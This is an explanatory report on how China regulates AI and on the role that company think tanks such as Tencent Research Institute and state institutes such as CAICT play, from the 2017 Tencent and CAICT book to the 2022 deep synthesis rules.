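# Chinese debate on AI safety and regulation, and the part played by industry think tanks

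## Who takes part in the Chinese debate on AI safety, and how rules are made

China regulates artificial intelligence through a series of specific rules and so far has no general AI law. Since 2021 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main regulator of online content, data and AI, has issued binding rules on the algorithms that recommend news and videos, on AI-generated images and sound, and on chatbots. Technology companies subject to these rules, such as Tencent, Alibaba and Huawei, also debate them before they are issued, through their own policy institutes and on committees with officials, state researchers and academics.

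The debate dates from 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Sheehan, 2023), points out that the plan also contained a timetable for regulating the technology. Most disputes since then have been about how dangerous AI is, and how much control the dangers justify when the country also badly wants the industry to grow.

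### Anquan: safety and security in one word

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean either safety, the absence of accidents and harm, or security, protection from an attacker or a political threat. Context often shows which one a writer means, but not always. When an alliance of Chinese AI companies and institutes set up an anquan committee in September 2023, Sheehan (2024) concluded in *Tracing the Roots of China’s AI Regulations* that the word appeared to carry both meanings. Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese documents in the newsletter ChinAI, writes "Safety/Security".

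The difference affects how developers must test their models. In 2025 China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media and official language, examined the AI anquan standards that the CAC had released that March. The standards require developers to guard against 31 risks, starting with breaches of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. Developers must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. One of the drafting bodies helped write sample questions that present advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

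A foreign reader who takes "AI safety" in the title of such a standard to mean runaway systems or biological weapons will misread it, though anquan covers those dangers too. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found both in the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a catalogue of risks and countermeasures from September 2025. China Media Project thinks Sheehan, Singer and other Western observers are too quick to see Chinese and foreign ideas of safety converging. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Sheehan and Singer also write that control of politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules, with other concerns in a supporting role. The framework, which covers the extreme risks, is not binding. When comparing a Chinese text with a foreign one, it helps to look beyond the title at what developers have to test for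 and whether those tests can be enforced.

### Companies, state institutes and regulators

The label "think tank" covers organizations with very different owners. Tencent Research Institute belongs to Tencent, which runs the WeChat app and a large games and media business. AliResearch belongs to the e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba. Both publish on policy questions in which their owners have a financial interest. Sheehan considers Tencent Research Institute's reports well researched and technically sophisticated, but notes that the conclusions of one were convenient for Tencent.

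The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which both promotes and regulates the technology industry. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of state-linked institutes from October 2024, CAICT has evaluated AI systems since 2018, and companies probably take part because a good score helps them sell. CAICT is easy to mistake for an industry body because it leads the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) in practice. Several ministries prompted the alliance's creation in 2017, and its members include private companies, state-owned enterprises and universities. AIIA pledges and tests are weak evidence of what companies themselves wanted, since a ministry's institute was involved in them.

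Public money also supports Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which build and test AI systems. Shanghai AI Lab mainly aims to help the Chinese AI industry and make technical breakthroughs, but its director, Zhou Bowen, has spoken publicly about loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of institutes launched in February 2025, presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

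Scholars supply much of the legal thinking. Xue Lan leads an institute for international AI governance at Tsinghua University. Sheehan names Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law among the notable academics in the debate. Two groups, one around Zhang's university and one at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research academy, have written complete draft AI laws, which have no official status. The newsletter AI Safety in China follows both groups closely.

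Concordia AI, which publishes the newsletter, also takes part in the debate. It is a Beijing organisation that belongs to neither a technology company nor a ministry, and it studies AI risk and convenes Chinese and foreign experts. In March 2024 it joined CAICT in collecting examples of good practice in managing the risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. English-language readers get much of their information on Chinese AI safety from Concordia AI, and its interest in extreme risks affects which documents it selects.

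Technical standards come from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, which works under the CAC and has company and institute members. In March 2026 it set up WG9, a working group solely for AI safety. Neither the chair, Zhou Bowen, nor any of the four vice-chairs comes from a company. The vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national computer emergency response centre, a research institute of the police ministry and a state centre for security testing.

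The CAC is both a party body and a government agency, and its main job has always been controlling online content. It writes the first draft of an AI rule, often with help from experts at other ministries' institutes, and then brings in MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security or the market regulator to sign the final version.

### Which documents bind

Official and semi-official texts on AI run from statutes down to pledges.

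| Instrument | Who issues it | Does it bind companies? |
|---|---|---|
| National law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Yes |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | Yes |
| Departmental measure | CAC, ministries and some other central agencies | Yes |
| Mandatory national standard | State Council, or a body it authorises | Yes |
| Recommended standard | Standards authority or a ministry | Not by itself |
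| Group standard | Associations and industry alliances | Only members that agree to it |
| Framework | TC260 and similar bodies | No |
| Voluntary commitment | The companies that sign | No |

China still has no dedicated AI law. The National People's Congress, China's legislature, put AI legislation on its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* found no official draft. The legislature did add an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in 2025, which AI Safety in China describes as a policy signal that gives developers no new duties.

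A full law also takes time to pass. Under the National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), the Standing Committee normally deliberates on a bill at three meetings before it votes, and opens the draft to public comment for at least 30 days. Departmental measures are quicker, and most AI regulation has taken this form. NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023) explains that ministries and certain other State Council agencies may issue these measures with binding force. The rules on recommendation algorithms, generative AI and "deep synthesis" (the Chinese regulatory term for AI-made or AI-altered text, images, sound and video) are all departmental measures.

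China's recommended standards can bind companies even though they are formally voluntary. Nobody may sell a product that fails a mandatory standard, while the state only "encourages" the use of recommended ones, according to *Standardization Law of People’s Republic of China* (2017), an English translation by the European standards project SESEC. But the same law requires a company to disclose which standards it follows, and makes it liable under civil law if its products fall short of them. A regulator can also make passing a recommended standard's tests a condition of launching a product. Developers of public chatbots must file with the CAC, and Sheehan reports that in 2023 officials began to withhold acceptance of a filing until they were satisfied with the model.

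The frameworks give companies advance notice of coming standards. TC260 issued its first Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and, four months later, a draft list of the standards needed to carry it out. Ten days after version 2.0 appeared, the committee was calling for organisations to help draft a standard on grading AI risks. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* interprets the yearly updates as the CAC's way of keeping its influence without rushing into new binding law.

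### From a problem to a rule

To find out where Chinese AI rules come from, Sheehan started with the finished texts and traced their terms and clauses backwards. The resulting model is a "policy funnel" of four layers:

1. **Real-world roots.** A new technology, a business model or a scandal creates a problem, and economic and political conditions limit the possible answers.
2. **Xi Jinping and party ideology.** The leader's priorities and the party's world view determine what kind of problem it is and exclude some solutions.
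3. **The "world of ideas".** Scholars, think tanks, journalists and corporate lobbyists argue over what to do.
4. **Party and state bureaucracies.** Officials select from these ideas, bargain with one another and write the rule.

Sheehan found little sign that Xi had managed the AI rules in detail. In a 2018 speech, Xi called for AI to be safe (or secure), reliable and controllable, and left others to work out what that required. Most of the activity was in the third and fourth layers, and proposals often moved back and forth between them.

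The case of food-delivery riders illustrates the model. Two platforms, Meituan and Ele.me, held 98 per cent of the market and used algorithms to set delivery times and pay. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* drew on years of fieldwork by Chinese sociologists to describe how the time limits pushed riders to run red lights. The article spread widely and state media joined in the criticism. It also suited the politics of the time, because Xi's "common prosperity" campaign against inequality was turning official attention to the large platforms. By the end of 2021 the CAC's rule on recommendation algorithms required platforms to protect workers' pay and rest, although the agency usually deals with online content. Advisers who had worked on the rule told Sheehan that the article was the spark. The rule targeted the companies and adopted ideas from journalists and academics.

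Company think tanks take part in the third layer, where they can supply terminology, a survey of foreign laws or a reason to delay regulation. CAICT does too, but it also has a second route into rule-making, because the CAC draws on ministry institutes when it drafts rules.

Drafting follows a fairly regular course, which Sheehan reconstructed for the first two algorithm rules. One bureau of the CAC takes charge and consults outsiders, sometimes more than a hundred for a single rule. Some give general advice, and others write passages of the text. The draft then goes to the CAC's other bureaus and after that to other ministries, with bargaining at both stages, before the CAC publishes it for public comment. Officials then revise it, send it round the ministries again and issue the final version.

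The model rests on CAC rules for public-facing online services, and a national law or a technical standard may take a different path. The third layer's influence is also in doubt. Geopolitechs observed in 2025 that academics kept debating AI governance intensely while the government grew more cautious, and that many of the discussions seemed to have little effect on policy. Xuechen Chen and Lu Xu are more hopeful. In a paper summarised in Northeastern University's *AI governance is not just top-down in China, research finds*, they argue that the state, companies and society "co-produce" the rules. But Chen concedes that how much power the non-state actors have needs further research.

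### The channels open to companies

Public comment is the most open channel. Anyone can compare a draft with the final text and see what changed, but they can seldom tell who asked for the change, since a ministry may have wanted the same thing as a commenter.

Companies' participation in standards committees is better documented. By law, committees made up of "relevant stakeholders" draft China's standards, and companies may also propose new ones. WG9's plenary meeting in May 2026 drew more than 350 people from over 200 organisations to discuss 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). Alibaba and Huawei appear in the acknowledgements of Framework 2.0. China Media Project counted ten companies that contributed to the CAC's 2025 standards and had also signed the industry's voluntary safety commitments of December 2024.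 Such lists show that a company took part, but not which clauses, if any, it changed.

A company can also publish jointly with a state institute, as Tencent's researchers did with CAICT in 2017. This brings the company's ideas closer to a ministry, but makes it hard to tell which ideas came from the company and which from the institute.

Closed consultations are the hardest channel to study and probably the most valuable. The CAC needs them because it relies partly on the companies it regulates to judge what is feasible. When its officials met ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to discuss the company's algorithms, they reportedly understood so little of the technical detail that ByteDance's staff resorted to metaphors. Some academic advisers publicize their role in a rule, but the membership of drafting groups often stays private.

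Some company founders and executives hold seats in the National People's Congress or in the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body. Thirty deputies to the congress can together submit a bill, but the congress's presidium decides whether it goes on the agenda. A deputy's proposal is therefore better evidence of what a company wants than of what the state intends to do.

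### Testing a claim of influence

When a company's proposal later appears in a rule, the proposal may have led to the rule, or the company may only have anticipated it. Three questions help to distinguish these cases.

- **Did the proposal come first?** Dates matter here, including the dates of earlier party documents and of drafts that circulated before publication.
- **Does the official text share its wording or substance?** An unusual term or a specific mechanism counts for much more than a common phrase such as "balancing development and safety".
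- **Is there another explanation?** A ministry, a public scandal, a foreign law or an older Chinese practice may account for the same result.

The hardest question is usually where the idea for a rule came from. The CAC's algorithm registry, in which companies must file details of their algorithms, has at least three possible sources. The legal scholar Liu Deliang called for one in 2016. During the CAC's consultations, an expert pointed to New York City's directory of the algorithms its agencies use. Chinese authorities had also long kept registers of websites, books and building projects. All three came before the rule and resemble it, so timing and resemblance alone don't show which one the CAC drew on. The influence of company proposals is also hard to trace. Tencent Research Institute promoted the term "deep synthesis" before the CAC adopted it, but Sheehan could not establish how the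 term reached the people writing the draft.

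## 2017: The Tencent and CAICT book and its chapter on strict rules for AI

Tencent joined the debate on controlling AI four years before the CAC finished its first algorithm rule. In November 2017 its think tank, Tencent Research Institute, published a 500-page Chinese book on AI and national strategy with CAICT's Internet Law Research Center, Tencent AI Lab, and Tencent's open platform for outside software developers. One chapter deals with strict rules to stop machines from threatening humanity. Others warn that regulating too early could stifle the technology. The State Council had issued its AI plan that July, so readers can compare the plan with what a large company and a ministry's institute published together four months later.

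The Chinese subtitle presents the book as a *zhuashou* (抓手, literally "handle") for national action on AI strategy. Officials use the word to mean a practical way to carry out a policy. The English edition, Tencent Research Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), has 32 chapters and the plainer subtitle "A National Strategic Initiative".

### Why Tencent wrote with a state institute

Interest in AI rose sharply in China after March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. In McKinsey Global Institute's *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding*, Ding says some people call the match China's "Sputnik moment". He adds that Megvii and YITU, two of the country's leading facial-recognition companies, had already started in 2011 and 2012. Tencent opened its AI Lab in April 2016. In the month the book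 came out, the Ministry of Science and Technology chose Tencent to run a national open platform for AI in medical imaging, so the company had a direct stake in the strategy it was writing about.

Tencent Research Institute describes itself as a "public strategy research unit" that promotes the orderly development of the digital economy. CAICT's law centre advises government departments on legislation and policy and organises contact between officials and companies.

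Such a partner was fairly clearly useful to Tencent, because officials can less easily dismiss a company's argument against early regulation as lobbying when a ministry's own institute has signed it. The people who advise on future rules will also have worked through the company's reasoning and accepted at least some of it. CAICT probably benefited too, from access to engineers and to a business already putting AI into products.

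All four bodies sign each chapter, and only a few passages, such as a survey in the first chapter, are clearly the work of one of them. CAICT took part through its law centre, so it may have contributed most to the legal and regulatory chapters, but that is a guess based on its expertise.

Ding came across the book while researching a report at Oxford and emailed translated chapters to colleagues. The emails grew into the ChinAI newsletter.

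### What the survey found about fear of AI

In May and June 2017, Tencent Research Institute surveyed 2,968 people online about AI. *Artificial Intelligence* reports that about two-thirds of the respondents were men and that more than half had jobs directly or indirectly connected with AI. The authors accept that the sample cannot represent China as a whole.

Among respondents who considered themselves very knowledgeable about AI, 83 per cent expected it to have a positive effect on society, compared with 59 per cent of those with little understanding of it. People who had used AI products were also more optimistic than those who had not, by about nine percentage points. The authors conclude that a lack of understanding may lead people into "ignorant fear". But the figures fit another explanation equally well: people who already like AI are more likely to read about it, use it and work with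 it. The authors' interpretation suits a company that sells AI, because the remedy for ignorance is education, whereas a well-founded fear might call for limits on the product.

Respondents distinguished between uses. For self-driving cars, 41 per cent were content for AI to do most of the work under human supervision. For medicine and diagnosis, 49 per cent wanted people to do most of the work, with AI in support. The authors write that users will trust AI only if developers can account for their algorithms, obey the law and protect personal data.

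They are less definite about machines more intelligent than people, which they write might bring "unimaginable risks". They believe artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human abilities, would have to be conscious, and that machine consciousness is a distant research goal. The need for consciousness is open to doubt, since a system could plan and act dangerously without any inner experience. But their view helps explain how they could treat AI as an ordinary growing industry in some chapters and as a possible threat to humanity in another.

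### The argument of the "strong regulations" chapter

Tencent Research Institute's *23 “Strong Regulations” for AI* (2021) is the chapter on that threat. It is the book's twenty-fourth chapter, although its title begins with 23.

It opens with Alan Turing, the British computing pioneer. Turing said in 1951 that even if people could keep machines in a subservient position, for instance by switching off the power at the right moments, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". In this scenario, people stay in charge but lose their standing as the most intelligent beings on Earth.

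The abstract then goes much further, reporting that "academic leaders" fear machines more intelligent than humans, which might threaten or even destroy humankind. It doesn't name these leaders, but the physicist Stephen Hawking is a likely candidate. Another chapter, Tencent Research Institute's *Challenges of AI Governance* (2021), lists among its references the 2016 speech in which Hawking said that AI could be the best or worst thing to happen to humanity. The abstract also doesn't explain how the harm would come about, for example through a machine that pursues a badly chosen goal or resists being switched off, so it is hard to say which rules would help.

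According to the abstract, government, industries and enterprises "are beginning to explore" strong regulations and "controlling spells" in response. The abstract describes work already under way, including by companies, and does not call on the legislature or a ministry to pass new rules.

The chapter concludes that AI should benefit people and be "safe, reliable, and controllable", so that it does not endanger humanity's survival. "Controllable" here clearly means that people can keep the machines in check. TC260 later listed a similar danger, loss of control, in its Safety Governance Framework.

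### Jungui and jinguzhou

"Strong regulations" in the chapter's English title translates *jungui* (军规), short for *junshi fagui*, military regulations. The word conveys how strictly people should follow the rules, whoever wrote them, but the English title makes the chapter sound like a demand for tough legislation. The translator explains in a note that the chapter concerns neither military uses of AI nor regulation by the armed forces.

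The translator also notes that the phrase often appears online as a reference to Joseph Heller's novel *Catch-22*. The novel's Chinese title means "Military Rule No. 22", so a heading with 23 *jungui* sounds like a play on it. A reader of the Chinese would expect a list of firm ground rules, not necessarily a statute.

"Controlling spells" translates *jinguzhou* (紧箍咒), the "band-tightening spell" from *Journey to the West*, a classic sixteenth-century novel. The Monkey King, who is far stronger than the monk he protects, wears a metal band around his head. When he misbehaves, the monk recites the spell and the band tightens until the pain forces him to obey.

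The comparison suits people who want to use a powerful technology but fear it. The monk needs the Monkey King's strength to finish the journey, and the spell lets him use it while keeping the Monkey King under control. But the spell works only while the monk can recite it, and in the novel he sometimes misjudges the Monkey King and punishes him wrongly. Rules for AI have similar weaknesses if regulators cannot enforce them or misunderstand the systems they control.

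### Where the 23 rules probably came from

The number in the title points to a foreign source, the 23 *Asilomar AI Principles*. Researchers and entrepreneurs drew them up in January 2017 at a conference in California organised by the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks from technology.

The themes match as well. The first principle in English says the goal of AI research should be "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence". A Chinese version translates "undirected" as *bu shou kongzhi* (not subject to control) and adds the word "human" in brackets. This turns a general statement about the purpose of research into one about keeping machines under human control, which is also how the chapter's abstract puts it. The principles are probably the source of the chapter's rules, since both the number and the theme match, but this is not proof.

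If the 23 rules are the Asilomar principles, supporters endorsed them by signing, but they have no legal force. Under two of the more demanding ones, systems that can improve themselves should be subject to strict safety and control measures, and people should plan for catastrophic risks in proportion to the expected harm. Others deal with research funding, privacy and the sharing of AI's benefits.

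The chapter is therefore best read as a sympathetic report of international proposals for principles and self-restraint. But the abstract lists government first among those exploring strict rules, so the authors evidently saw a role for the state.

### What the authors wanted from regulators

Three later chapters on governance set out that role. In *From Internet Governance to AI Governance*, Tencent Research Institute (2021) and its partners contrast governance with an older model of "management", in which the government gives orders. They argue that this older model is costly and inefficient because officials often know less than the people they regulate. In the newer model, companies and civil society stand "shoulder to shoulder" with the government, consultation and guidance become more common, and society regulates more of its own affairs.

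The argument starts from a real problem, which is that regulators know less than the companies they regulate. CAC officials, for example, later struggled to understand ByteDance's algorithms. This can justify either inviting companies to help write the rules or ordering them to disclose what they know. The book favours cooperation, while the CAC has since done both.

*Challenges of AI Governance* argues that regulation should arrive at the right moment. Early research needs "loose soil", the authors write, and intervening too soon amounts to strangling the technology "in the cradle". But once AI spreads through society without a governing body, companies are slow to adopt it, nobody knows who is responsible for what, and moral worries grow.

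It is difficult to tell when AI has matured enough for regulation, and the chapter's abstract gives no test. The British scholar David Collingridge described the general problem in 1980. While a technology is new, society can still change its course but cannot yet foresee the harm. By the time the harm is visible, the technology may be too entrenched to change easily. Under shared governance, the companies would have a large say in deciding when AI had reached that point, because they know most about their products.

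Tencent Research Institute's *AI Governance* (2021) is the chapter with the most direct message for officials. It argues that effective regulation requires "sufficient empirical research" and has to fit the industry's stage of development. It adds that many new products fall into a regulatory vacuum, and that if officials apply old rules to them indiscriminately, the rules will work badly and be more likely to "kill technological innovation".

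None of this amounts to opposition to law. A technology company might even want more of it; a developer of self-driving cars, for example, needs official permission to test them on public roads. *Challenges of AI Governance* cites a Chinese article on why road tests in China were running late, and a note in *AI Governance* cites California's rules for testing cars without a driver. Those rules took effect in April 2018, so the authors or their translator must have updated the text after the Chinese edition. The English wording is therefore good evidence of the book's general position, but slightly weaker evidence of exactly what Tencent and CAICT wrote in 2017.

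The authors asked the state to leave early research alone, to study a product before writing rules for it, and to involve companies in the process. Despite the fear of dangerous machines in the earlier chapter, they did not ask for a licence to train advanced systems or for any other binding limit on research.

### The State Council's plan of July 2017

The government's own plan, the State Council's *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), is dated 8 July and was made public on 20 July. It appeared amid great enthusiasm for AI. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017), by DigiChina, a group that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy, describes a country full of flashy AI conferences, where every mid-sized technology company seemed to want to show off a self-driving car.

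| | The Tencent and CAICT book | The State Council's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Machines that threaten humanity, unclear responsibility, moral worries | Jobs, privacy, law and ethics, national security, social stability |
| Instruments | Principles, consultation, self-management, rules suited to the industry | Laws, ethical norms, standards, safety assessment, supervision, penalties |
| Timing | When the technology has matured | Targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030 |
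| Companies | Partners in governance | Leaders in technology and product standards, under state supervision |
| Growth | A reason to regulate late and with care | The main purpose, with targets in yuan |

The State Council's AI plan, *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), puts growth first. It opens by calling on China to seize a strategic opportunity and build a first-mover advantage. It describes AI as a new focus of international competition and a technology that other major powers use to strengthen their economies and protect their security. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan set a target of more than 150 billion yuan for the core AI industry by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and one trillion by 2030. The State Council was already convinced that AI mattered to the economy, and Tencent and CAICT warned that careless regulation could put that growth at risk.

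The two texts differ most over risk. The plan covers problems that a government can expect to face, such as lost jobs, invasions of privacy and threats to social stability. It comes closest to the book's warnings about dangerous machines in a short passage on international cooperation, which proposes joint research on "robot alienation" and safety supervision. The plan does not define the first term, which may refer to robots that escape human control. In 2017, then, Tencent and its partners wrote more openly about a threat to the human species than the State Council did. They risked little by doing so, because they did not call for legal rules to address it.

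The plan proposes more policy tools than the book does. It calls for research into civil and criminal liability, a system to trace who is responsible when AI causes harm, and early safety legislation on self-driving cars and service robots. It also calls for supervision of algorithms from design to use, and tougher penalties for misusing data and violating privacy. Like the book, the plan encourages companies to discipline themselves, but it combines this with state supervision.

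The book and the State Council's plan also differed on timing. The book recommended that regulators wait for the technology, while the plan committed the state to a schedule. The State Council wanted the first ethical norms, policies and regulations in some areas of AI by 2020. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, by MERICS, a German research institute that specialises in China, gives the later stages as an initial system of laws, ethical norms and safety assessment by 2025 and a comprehensive one by 2030. The state kept to the schedule only in part, since it still had no general AI law in 2025.

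The State Council's plan also promises "safe, reliable and controllable" AI, but it came out four months before the Chinese edition of the book, so the State Council cannot have taken the phrase from the published book. Tencent and CAICT more likely borrowed it from the plan, or both texts drew on older official language. China's National Security Law of 2015 had already called for core network technology to be "secure and controllable", which in that setting had much to do with independence from foreign suppliers. The book gave the official phrase a further meaning by tying it to human survival.

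Work on the two texts overlapped. Tencent's survey was finished before the plan came out, and one source in *Challenges of AI Governance* is dated 8 July 2017, the day of the State Council's notice. Comparing the published texts cannot establish whether Tencent or CAICT privately passed on ideas while officials were drafting the plan.

The phrase remained in use. *China's Normative Systems for Responsible AI* quotes a 2018 speech in which Xi combined it with a call for more research into AI's potential risks and how to prevent them. Tencent Research Institute kept "reliable" and "controllable" when it set out the company's principles for AI.

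## 2018 to 2022: Company principles, deepfakes and the first binding rules

In late 2018, a year after Tencent's book with CAICT, the company's founder and chief executive, Pony Ma, proposed that AI should be available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable. Jason Si, the dean of Tencent Research Institute, shortened these four principles to ARCC, pronounced "ark" after Noah's. Over the next three years, research institutes, an industry alliance and a committee under the science ministry published their own voluntary principles. Meanwhile, the CAC prepared China's first two binding rules on algorithms, one of which used a name that Tencent had promoted.

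### Principles without an enforcer

Tencent Research Institute's requirements for "controllable" AI were that people keep effective control, that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks, and that someone define where AI may be used. For any future artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence, the institute also invoked the precautionary principle, which means guarding against a serious harm before there is proof that it will happen.

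*These rules could save humanity from the threat of rogue AI* (2019), a World Economic Forum essay on Tencent's framework, is less cautious. It says people must "always" be in charge, but that worries about extinction should not hold back new technology. It calls for precautions against "foreseeable risks", which leaves developers a lot of freedom because the dangers of a machine nobody has built are hard to foresee.

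The essay places ARCC at the mild end of a spectrum from social conventions and self-regulation to criminal and international law. It predicts new laws on AI and argues that companies should have to tell customers about a system's purpose, limitations and impact. The Tencent executive Seng Yee Lau sounded less keen on compulsion. According to the marketing news service WARC, Lau traced the company's slogan "tech for good" to the idea that good comes from within a person rather than from government enforcement.

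Companies also endorsed principles written by others. On 25 May 2019 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released the Beijing AI Principles together with Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry league that included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent (Xinhua, *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation*, 2019). Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the drafting. The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019) encourage continuous research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence under the heading "Long-term Planning".

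The AIIA, the CAICT-led industry alliance, drafted a "joint pledge" at about the same time. *Chinese AI Alliance Drafts Self-Discipline 'Joint Pledge'* (New America/DigiChina, 2019) calls the alliance "pseudo-official" and lists Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei among its 29 council vice-chairs. The pledge's clause on control is the most practical in any of these texts. Signatories would make sure that people can supervise a system and promptly take it over, to avoid the effects of "loss of system control". But the signatories would police themselves, and the alliance alone would revise and interpret the text.

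The science ministry's expert committee issued eight governance principles on 17 June 2019. Under the clause on control, translated in DigiChina's *Chinese Expert Group Offers ‘Governance Principles’ for ‘Responsible AI’* (2019), developers should keep improving reliability and controllability and "gradually" make systems auditable and open to supervision. The clause includes nothing as concrete as having a human take over from the system. In another principle, the committee called for research into the risks of increasingly advanced AI. It did not name anyone to enforce the principles, and Zeng told China Daily that the key to putting them into practice was more education for developers and the public.

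In September 2021 the same committee issued an ethics code with six basic norms, including controllability, according to China Justice Observer's *China Issues Code of Ethics for New-Generation AI* (2021). Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated the code in *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) and found no enforcement method or punishments in it.

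| Text | Who wrote it | On control | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARCC, 2018 | Tencent and its think tank | People always in charge; any future AGI must serve humanity | The company |
| Beijing AI Principles, May 2019 | Research institutes, with companies endorsing | Research on AGI and superintelligence | Nobody |
| AIIA draft pledge, June 2019 | An alliance led by CAICT | Human supervision and prompt takeover | The signatories |
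| Governance principles, June 2019 | Science ministry's expert committee | Gradual progress towards auditable systems | Nobody named |
| Ethics code, September 2021 | The same committee | Human control over AI and responsibility for it | Nobody named |

As with the 2017 book, the companies gave up very little by agreeing to these principles. Some of the vocabulary did appear in the binding rules. Both CAC rules require companies to set up ethics reviews, and both encourage industry self-discipline. But neither mentions AGI or loss of control, and "controllable" appears only in the deep synthesis rules, where it describes the technical safeguards a provider must have.

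### From face swaps to "deep synthesis"

The CAC's second rule grew out of public alarm about deepfake videos. In China the technology was first called *shendu weizao* (深度伪造, "deep forgery"), a translation of "deepfake". Sheehan dates the alarm to February 2019, when a user known as "Face Change Bro" replaced one actress's face with another's in a clip from a 1994 television drama. The clip went viral, and the user took it down within two days and apologised. In April legislators working on the civil code announced a ban on using "information technology fabrication" to violate a person's rights to their own likeness.

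The face-swapping app Zao came out that August and within days was the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store. The press and the public worried about privacy and false information, and journalists asked the CAC's deputy director about regulating the app. In November the CAC and two other agencies issued a rule on online audio and video. It banned the use of deep learning to make fake news and required conspicuous labels on "false audiovisual information". Sheehan thinks the rule was probably a rushed response to the outcry over Zao, with a vague scope and vague labelling requirements.

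The CAC was also preparing something more thorough. Early in 2019 it had asked the AIIA to form a committee on AI's role in online content, which took up deepfakes and recommendation algorithms. In January 2020 the committee began asking companies to describe their software for making or detecting deepfakes and to send in any suggestions.

Tencent Research Institute published its own report that May, with a title announcing the first year of deep synthesis as a business. The institute called it "amateur and unscientific" to use "deepfake" for all AI-generated content, and proposed *shendu hecheng* (深度合成, "deep synthesis") as a neutral replacement. The report covered uses in entertainment, education and health care, dangers such as fraud and election interference, and American, European and Chinese rules. But the institute denied that the technology would erode truth in society, and advised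 governments to be tolerant and prudent and not to rush.

The report served Tencent's interests as a media and games company, but the argument also had merit. At the time, Chinese writers used "deepfake" for many harmless applications, and "generative AI" was not yet a common term in policy debates.

Tencent repeated the message in July 2020 in a company white paper, which is separate from the May report. Hao (2020) reported in *The owner of WeChat thinks deepfakes could actually be good* that Tencent called deepfake technology "highly creative and groundbreaking" in the white paper and urged regulators to "be prudent". In the Chinese text, Tencent also recommended testing new things in pilots first and asked lawmakers to consider international competition and the technology's economic value. Tencent (2020) launched the paper at a conference in Shanghai together with an AI entertainment platform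 and an AI console for broadcasters, so it was asking regulators to be prudent about products it had just begun to sell.

Three days later, Tencent Research Institute published *“AI深度合成”首次纳入民法典* (2020) ("AI deep synthesis" included in the civil code for the first time). "Deep synthesis" was the Tencent researchers' own term and does not appear in the code, whose clause on likeness refers to fabrication.

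Officials took longer to change their vocabulary. In December 2020 an outline issued by the party's Central Committee to guide five years of lawmaking still called for action on "deepfakes". The CAC used the term "deep synthesis" in the title of its draft rules, published on 28 January 2022. It signed the final version with MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security on 25 November 2022, and the rules took effect on 10 January 2023.

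### What the deep synthesis rules require

The Chinese central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) define deep synthesis to include generated text, question-and-answer dialogue, synthetic voices, music, image enhancement and restoration, digital characters and virtual scenes, as well as face swapping. They impose duties both on the companies that offer a service and on their "technical supporters", the suppliers of the underlying technology.

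- **Labels.** Providers must attach a mark that does not interfere with use to everything their users generate or edit. Content that might mislead the public, such as a cloned voice or a realistic face, also needs a conspicuous label. Nobody may remove or hide these labels.
- **Identity.** Providers must verify users' real identities, for example by mobile number or identity card, before letting them publish.
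- **Content.** Providers must review what users put in as well as what comes out, keep logs, and report illegal material. They must rebut rumours made with their tools. Neither providers nor users may create fake news.
- **Consent.** A provider or supplier of tools for editing faces or voices must prompt users to notify the person concerned and obtain separate consent.
- **Assessment and filing.** Providers and suppliers must assess the security of tools that edit faces or voices, or that make other content which might affect national security or "the nation's image". Services able to influence public opinion must file with the CAC, and so must their technical suppliers.

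App stores have to check whether a service has completed its assessment and filing. If the authorities find a serious information security risk, they can tell a provider to stop registering users or to suspend the service.

Set beside Tencent's two publications of 2020, the rules give the company a mixed result.

| Part of the rules | What Tencent had argued | Outcome for Tencent |
|---|---|---|
| The term "deep synthesis" | Drop "deepfake" as a general name | Adopted |
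| A definition that covers most AI-made content | Use an inclusive term | Adopted, but it brings more products under the rules |
| The technology stays legal, with labels | Do not obstruct useful applications | Compatible, though labels date from 2019 |
| Encouragement of industry self-discipline | Reported on self-regulation as one response | Included, alongside state supervision |
| Immediate national application | Run pilots first | Not adopted |
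| Identity checks and review of prompts | Be tolerant and prudent | Against its interest |
| Filing and assessment by technical suppliers | Be tolerant and prudent | Against its interest as a supplier |

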